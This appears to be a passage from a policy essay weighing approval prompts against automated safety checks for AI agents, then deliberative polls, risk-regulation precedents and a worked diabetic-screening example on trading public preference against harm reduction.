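AI companies' products reveal more about their view of human control than their posts do. An AI agent that edits files, sends emails or spends money can ask its user to approve each step, or a second program can check the steps automatically. Approval requests give the user visible control, while the automatic check is a statistical safeguard that most users never notice.

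Anthropic has reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve the great majority of permission requests. It gives "approval fatigue", in which people who get constant requests stop reading them, as a reason to ask less often. It has published two alternatives. One limits the agent to certain files and websites, so that fewer actions need permission. The other uses a separate model to check each action and block those that look dangerous, though Anthropic acknowledges that this model misses some of them.

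A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 10 of them dangerous. A perfectly careful user refuses those 10 and approves 99% of the requests. Someone who refuses one in twenty at random, without reading them, approves only 95% but has just a 5% chance of stopping each dangerous action. To tell these users apart, a developer has to know which requests were dangerous. One way is to plant harmless fakes, as some security teams do with phishing emails.

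The two methods also catch different problems. A user asked to approve deleting a folder may not know that another program depends on that folder, but a second model might detect this. Only the user knows whether they want to spend £400 on a flight to Lisbon. It makes sense to ask people about purchases, messages in their name and anything else that depends on what they want, and to leave most technical checks to software. Asking about everything best fits the slogan of human control, but it probably protects people least because they have to spot the important question among hundreds of trivial ones. It can also shift blame to a user who clicked "yes" without understanding the request.

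### Which arrangements earn acceptance, and which reduce harm?

The right to contest a decision is arguably the best way to both win public acceptance and find errors. It gives the person affected a reason to accept the system, and it can send reviewers the cases most likely to be wrong. The GDPR secures only part of that benefit, because a company can weaken the right by adding a nominal reviewer, and Article 22 doesn't require anyone to record how often reviewers change a decision.

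Article 14 has a strong democratic basis, since the elected European Parliament and the member states' governments adopted it, but its effect on safety is unproven. It will probably help most with systems that make many mistakes. With very accurate ones, it could add errors unless reviewers concentrate on doubtful cases.

External audits and automatic checks on agents are more promising ways to reduce the risks of advanced AI, because they can look for faults that a person watching the screen would miss. This judgement is based on their design, since nobody has shown how much harm they prevent. They also do less for legitimacy. Executives and officials negotiated the six companies' pledges, and the public can't vote on them and has no right to see the results. Publication alone isn't enough either. A city can pass an audit law openly, as with Local Law 144, and still learn little if employers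 can decide that it doesn't cover them.

The understanding between Trump and Xi has so far done the least on either count. Most people would probably welcome it, but that isn't a reason to rely on it. Until the two governments write down which decisions need a human and how much time that human must have, neither their citizens nor their armed forces can tell whether anyone is keeping the promise.

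## How can a decision give weight to both?

Someone who has to choose between a popular safeguard and a more effective one should first find out whether people still want the popular one once they know the facts. An ordinary poll can't show this, because most respondents haven't seen the evidence. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a sample of the public, then give participants balanced briefings and let them discuss the subject in small groups and question competing experts. They then survey the participants again.

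### What people want after discussing it

In November 2025, Meta and Stanford University held a deliberative poll of 319 Americans on glasses with built-in AI that can record what the wearer sees (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026). An advisory committee vetted the briefings, which gave arguments for and against each proposal. Software moderated the video discussions and nudged people to speak. The table shows support for three proposals about who decides what the glasses record. The last two columns leave out people who didn't know or didn't answer.

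| Who decides what to record | All participants, before | All participants, after | With an answer, before | With an answer, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user | 72.5% | 85.5% | 81% | 87% |
| The glasses, but they ask permission first | 41.3% | 46.0% | 49% | 48% |
| The glasses alone | 18.2% | 16.0% | 21% | 17% |

About half of the 13-point rise in support for user control came from people who had no answer at first. The rest suggests that discussion somewhat strengthened the preference. The share of participants who thought AI had a good effect on their lives also rose, from 38% to 47%. If people wanted control only because AI was unfamiliar, their support for it should have fallen as they became more positive about the technology.

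But the participants worried mostly about privacy, and none of the proposals involved a measured loss of safety. Giving wearers control over the glasses doesn't protect strangers they choose to film. Participants seem to have recognized this, because opposition to having no rules in public places rose from 48% to 65%, and support for letting workplaces and schools set their own rules rose from 63% to 80%.

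A larger forum on AI agents that month involved 503 people in the United States and India and six companies (Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash), according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*. Participants liked agents for low-risk tasks but were wary of using them for medical and financial ones. They were more open to risky uses if the agent protected their privacy or needed their approval before finalising an action.

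To learn whether people would still want to approve each action, organisers would have to tell them about approval fatigue and then offer alternatives. *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, a Collective Intelligence Project survey of more than 1,000 people, suggests some. About eight in ten respondents preferred systems that ask permission in high-stakes settings, even if that makes them slower. But three quarters also said automatic refunds for an AI's financial mistakes were very important, and people wanted mistakes to be easy to undo. Refunds and undo buttons help even when someone has approved an action without paying attention.

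### Does anyone have to act on the result?

None of these exercises was binding. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) lists what the company learned from the forum and calls public consultation "an important step", but includes no commitment to change any product. In Belgium, 60 randomly chosen citizens discussed AI policy over several weekends in early 2024, and their conclusions were also advisory.

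Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project had about 1,000 Americans draft principles for an AI constitution, as Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI* describes. Anthropic later added one of these principles, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution it used for its commercial models, but the company chose which principle to take. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) found no similar exercise that included other countries.

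Colorado shows that a public forum may have little influence even when it discusses a real law. A 2024 act gave people the right to get a statement of reasons, correct their data and, where feasible, appeal to a human when a high-risk AI system contributed to a decision against them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. In October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed the act's proposals in a deliberative poll (the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*). The following May, before the act had taken effect, the legislature voted to repeal significant parts of it (EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, 2026). The replacement relies on existing discrimination law and imposes no separate duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law,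 but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026).

It wasn't undemocratic for the legislature to decide for itself, because voters had elected its members and not the 52 Coloradans. In a random sample of 52, a result of 50% also has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. But an organiser who doesn't want to be bound by the recommendations can still promise beforehand to answer each one publicly and give reasons for rejecting it. That would take very little effort, and participants would know what to expect in return for their time.

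### Who sets the questions, and who stays to answer them?

Whoever organises a forum chooses what it is about. According to Democracy Technologies, Meta's was the first deliberative poll that a private company had started to collect opinions on its own products. When the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab announced the agents forum in *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*, it promised feedback on questions "the AI industry is considering". One of Meta's guiding questions was where users see the most value in agents. These are reasonable questions for a company, but someone who thinks agents should stay out of medicine might have put others first. Outside groups vetted the agents forum's briefings for balance and accuracy, which helps more with the answers than with the choice of questions. Organisers could also let critics write some of the proposals and let participants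 add their own.

People also drop out of deliberative polls. Serban's *Deliberating AI in India* describes a national poll in which 1,068 people took the initial survey but only 271 completed the one after deliberation. If the people who stayed were keener on AI or had more free time, weighting the results by age and sex wouldn't fully correct for it. Even a sample that starts out typical may have an unusual discussion. The Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* acknowledges that using such polls as a benchmark means assuming that another random sample would have changed its mind in roughly the same way.

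A deeper objection applies even when everything goes well. The participants have learned things that other people haven't, so they no longer resemble the public they represent. The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that asking everyone else to accept their conclusions means asking for blind deference, much as technocrats do.

A regulator needs separate evidence of what people would want if they knew more and of how many will ride. Suppose a forum of 300 residents hears the crash figures and comes to support the audited standard. Other residents, who haven't heard the figures, may still refuse to ride. The forum is therefore the better guide to informed preferences, while an ordinary survey, or better still a trial, is the better guide to how many people will ride.

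Discussion may not produce a single answer anyway. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed what 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote when asked how an AI should behave. Truthfulness came up in 49% of the answers, but fewer than a quarter mentioned most other values, and people disagreed about what truthfulness meant. Some wanted guardrails and others wanted them gone. (These were short, unprepared answers from English-speaking online workers, so they say little about where a discussion would have ended.)

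### How risk regulators have handled it

The US National Research Council faced this problem in 1996, after long disputes over nuclear waste and toxic chemicals. Its report *Understanding Risk* recommends alternating from the start between analysis, in which experts use rigorous methods to answer factual questions, and deliberation, in which people discuss what matters and what to do. Experts study the questions that come up in deliberation, and people then discuss the results and raise new questions.

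The main reason to start early is that experts can do careful work on the wrong question. In East Liverpool, Ohio, officials ordered test burns at a hazardous waste incinerator to reduce uncertainty about its risks, but the controversy got worse. Some residents thought that approving an incinerator would encourage companies to produce more waste. Others feared that so much money would be spent on the plant before the tests ended that the government couldn't refuse it. More precise emissions figures couldn't have resolved either concern. A city invites the same fear about investment if it lets a robotaxi company build depots before deciding on safety rules.

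*Understanding Risk* gives three reasons to involve the public: government needs the consent of the governed, people outside the agencies know useful things, and participation may reduce conflict. AIDS drugs illustrate the second reason. American regulators had become cautious about new drugs after bad experiences with side effects. Patients' activists and doctors persuaded them that some of their usual assumptions didn't fit a fatal epidemic, and the regulators created faster procedures for certain cases.

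Analysis still can't determine the final choice, because no calculation shows whether a 30% lifetime risk of cancer for one person is worse than a 15% risk for two. The method is also less proven than it sounds. The National Academies admit that many of their examples were never carefully evaluated and that nobody has clearly defined success.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) put some public concerns into numbers. Its 2001 guide *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* sorts risks into unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable. A risk in the middle group is tolerable only if the operator keeps reducing it until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. For a member of the public, the upper limit of tolerable risk is about a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year, and a risk below about 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. HSE also considers "societal concerns",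 which arise when an accident could provoke a social or political reaction. For a single industrial site, it suggested that the chance of an accident killing 50 or more people should be no more than 1 in 5,000 a year.

That last limit gives extra weight to disasters, as a risk-averse public might want. The automated check, with its 1% yearly chance of killing 1,000 people, would be at fifty times the limit, even though it had fewer expected deaths than the human inspectors. Such a limit is useful because everyone can see it before the argument starts. But HSE's definition of societal concern includes damage to the institutions responsible for protecting people, such as the government of the day, and a critic could fairly ask why that should count as a harm.

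Officials may also misjudge what the public is asking for. Helsloot and Schmidt (2012), in *The Intractable Citizen and the Single-Minded Risk Expert*, argue that safety rules too often cost more than they are worth, partly because officials misunderstand how the public regards risk. The *Opening Editorial to the Special Issue on the Risk Regulation Reflex* (2012) describes another article from the same Dutch government programme, in which van Eeten and Bouder found that politicians tend to assume citizens won't accept any risk, whereas citizens weigh many moral considerations besides the level of safety.

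Helsloot and Schmidt also blame single-minded risk experts for expensive safeguards, though experts are usually pictured as resisting what frightened citizens demand. An expert who thinks about one hazard all day may want more protection from it than the public does. Some of the research Helsloot and Schmidt draw on is small, including three online discussions that each lasted a week and involved twenty people. Still, a council about to require monitors because "people won't accept anything less" can check cheaply whether that is true.

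### Four ways to combine the aims

If the preference is real and lasts after people learn the facts, the most obvious compromise is to keep the stronger safeguard and add the visible one. The city would require both a monitor and an audited crash rate. Paying for both may raise fares enough to drive riders away. The arrangement can also fail if nobody has decided which safeguard prevails when they conflict. In 2002, two aircraft were on a collision course over Überlingen, Germany. One crew received an automatic instruction to climb and an air traffic controller's instruction to descend. The crew obeyed the controller, but the other aircraft was also descending on its own system's advice, and 71 people died in the collision. Pilots now have instructions to follow the automatic system.

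A regulator can address the concern behind the public's preference by other means, such as an appeal or a named person who is accountable for the system. Appeals take staff time. Some companies and schools warned that Colorado's 2024 law would tie up most of their staff in appeals, according to TSS Colorado's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations*, and a proposed replacement limited human review to what is "commercially reasonable".

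The warning depends on how many people appeal. If a university rejects 15,000 applicants and each appeal takes half an hour, appeals from a tenth of them would take 750 hours. If everybody appealed, the work would take 7,500 hours, or about a year for four people. That is a real expense, but it would not take up most of a university's staff.

Appeals fail when the person who hears them assumes the machine is right. British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices in cases that used evidence from Horizon, a faulty accounting system. Many had complained that the software was wrong, but the Post Office insisted that it was reliable. Naming a responsible official can also fail people if that official takes the blame for a system they have no power to change. And if voters wanted monitors to protect drivers' jobs, neither an appeal nor a named official protects those jobs.

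The third option is to adopt the popular measure with an end date and a test. American regulators did something similar with drinking water. Disinfectants kill germs but leave by-products that may be harmful, and in 1992 and 1993 the interested parties met to negotiate limits. They lacked data on the germs in untreated water, so they proposed setting a provisional limit, requiring large suppliers to collect the missing data, and reconsidering the limit in a few years. This gave everyone some immediate protection while the science was still unsettled.

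The drawback is any extra harm that occurs while the weaker measure is in force. The schedule may also slip, as it did when the Environmental Protection Agency issued the first limits in 1998 but revised ones only in 2006. Some temporary measures stay in force after they were due to end. The European Union restricted liquids in hand luggage in 2006, after police uncovered a plot to bomb airliners, and planned to end the restrictions by April 2013, but they remained after that date. A council that tries monitors for two years should therefore make the rule lapse unless it votes to renew it, and should decide in advance what result would justify renewal. It should also check that two years is long enough to learn anything from the test.

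Finally, elected officials can limit the extra harm they will accept for the sake of legitimacy. A council might say that it will respect the public's choice of safeguard as long as the choice causes no more than two extra serious injuries a year. An explicit limit lets the council defend its decision and lets voters judge it at the next election. It is also politically risky, because critics will accuse the council of agreeing to let two more people be seriously injured each year.

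A ceiling on each rule can also allow too much harm in total. Ten rules that each stay within the limit could together cause 20 extra injuries, perhaps all to cyclists, so the ceiling should cover the rules combined and limit the risk to any one group. A limit set in a calm year may also not last after a disaster. The Ladbroke Grove rail crash, for example, led to calls for costlier train protection.

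### Choosing between 10 and 14

In an invented example, a health service plans to use AI to screen diabetic patients' eyes for damage that can lead to blindness. It can have a second program check every result and auditors track missed cases, or have a clinician approve every result. If all the patients attended screening, the service expects 10 a year would lose their sight with the automated check and 14 with clinician approval, because busy clinicians would wrongly overrule some of the AI's warnings. If nobody attended, 40 a year would lose their sight.

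On those figures the automated check is better. But surveys suggest that only 70% of patients would attend without a clinician, compared with 85% with one. If *h* is the harm at full attendance and *u* is the share who attend, the total harm is

*uh* + 40(1 − *u*)

With the automated check, that gives 7 cases a year among patients who attend and 12 among those who don't, for a total of 19. With clinician approval, it gives 11.9 and 6, for a total of 17.9. Clinician approval looked 40% worse before, but it now results in slightly fewer cases.

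A lead of 1.1 cases a year is small compared with the uncertainty. Suppose the figure of 10 is equally likely to be 6, 10 or 14, and the figure of 14 is independently equally likely to be 11, 14 or 17. Clinician approval then gives the lower total in six of the nine combinations, but in only three if it brings in 78% of patients instead of 85%.

So the service should study attendance first, which it can do quickly because every invitation provides some evidence. By contrast, it would need about 12 years to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 10 and 14 cases a year, even if each safeguard covered a whole population of this size.

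The service might not need to choose between the two. If clinicians could add warnings but not cancel them, the combined safeguard might reduce the harm at full attendance to 9. With 85% attendance, the total would be about 13.7, well below either safeguard alone, and the service would have to decide whether the reduction in harm justified the clinicians' pay. A cheaper option is to keep the automated check and promise a conversation with a clinician to every patient who wants one. That would work better than clinician approval if it raised attendance from 70% to just 74%. Spending the money on reminder calls might also work better than clinician approval.

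The table shows what would make the automated check the better choice if only one thing in the original comparison changed.

| Step | Fact or value? | The automated check becomes better if... |
|---|---|---|
| Harm at full attendance: 10 with the check, 14 with clinicians | Fact, though uncertain | the first figure is below about 8.4, or the second is above about 15.3 |
| Attendance: 70% with the check, 85% with clinicians | Fact, though uncertain | the first figure is above 74%, or the second is below 81% |
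| Harm if nobody attends: 40 | Fact, though uncertain | it is below about 33 |
| A case the screening misses counts the same as one in a patient who stayed away | Value | a missed case counts more than about 1.2 times as much |
| How much extra harm to accept for a choice the public prefers | Value | (this matters only once the check is ahead) |

The fourth step is easy to overlook because it looks like arithmetic. Someone could argue that the service is responsible for the patients it screens and much less responsible for adults who ignore an invitation. Someone else could reply that many of those adults can't get time off work or have good reason to distrust hospitals. Better data on why people stay away would help people assess these arguments but couldn't settle the disagreement.

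The last step applies if the popular choice turns out to be less effective. Suppose a trial finds that clinician approval would bring in 78% of patients. Clinician approval would then lead to about 19.7 cases a year, 0.7 more than the automated check. If elected officials had set a ceiling of one extra case a year, and patients still wanted a clinician after hearing this result, the service could use clinician approval. If the trial instead found that attendance was 70% either way, the difference would be 2.8 cases, which is above the ceiling, so the service could not use it. Analysts can calculate these differences, but someone the public can vote out has to set the ceiling.
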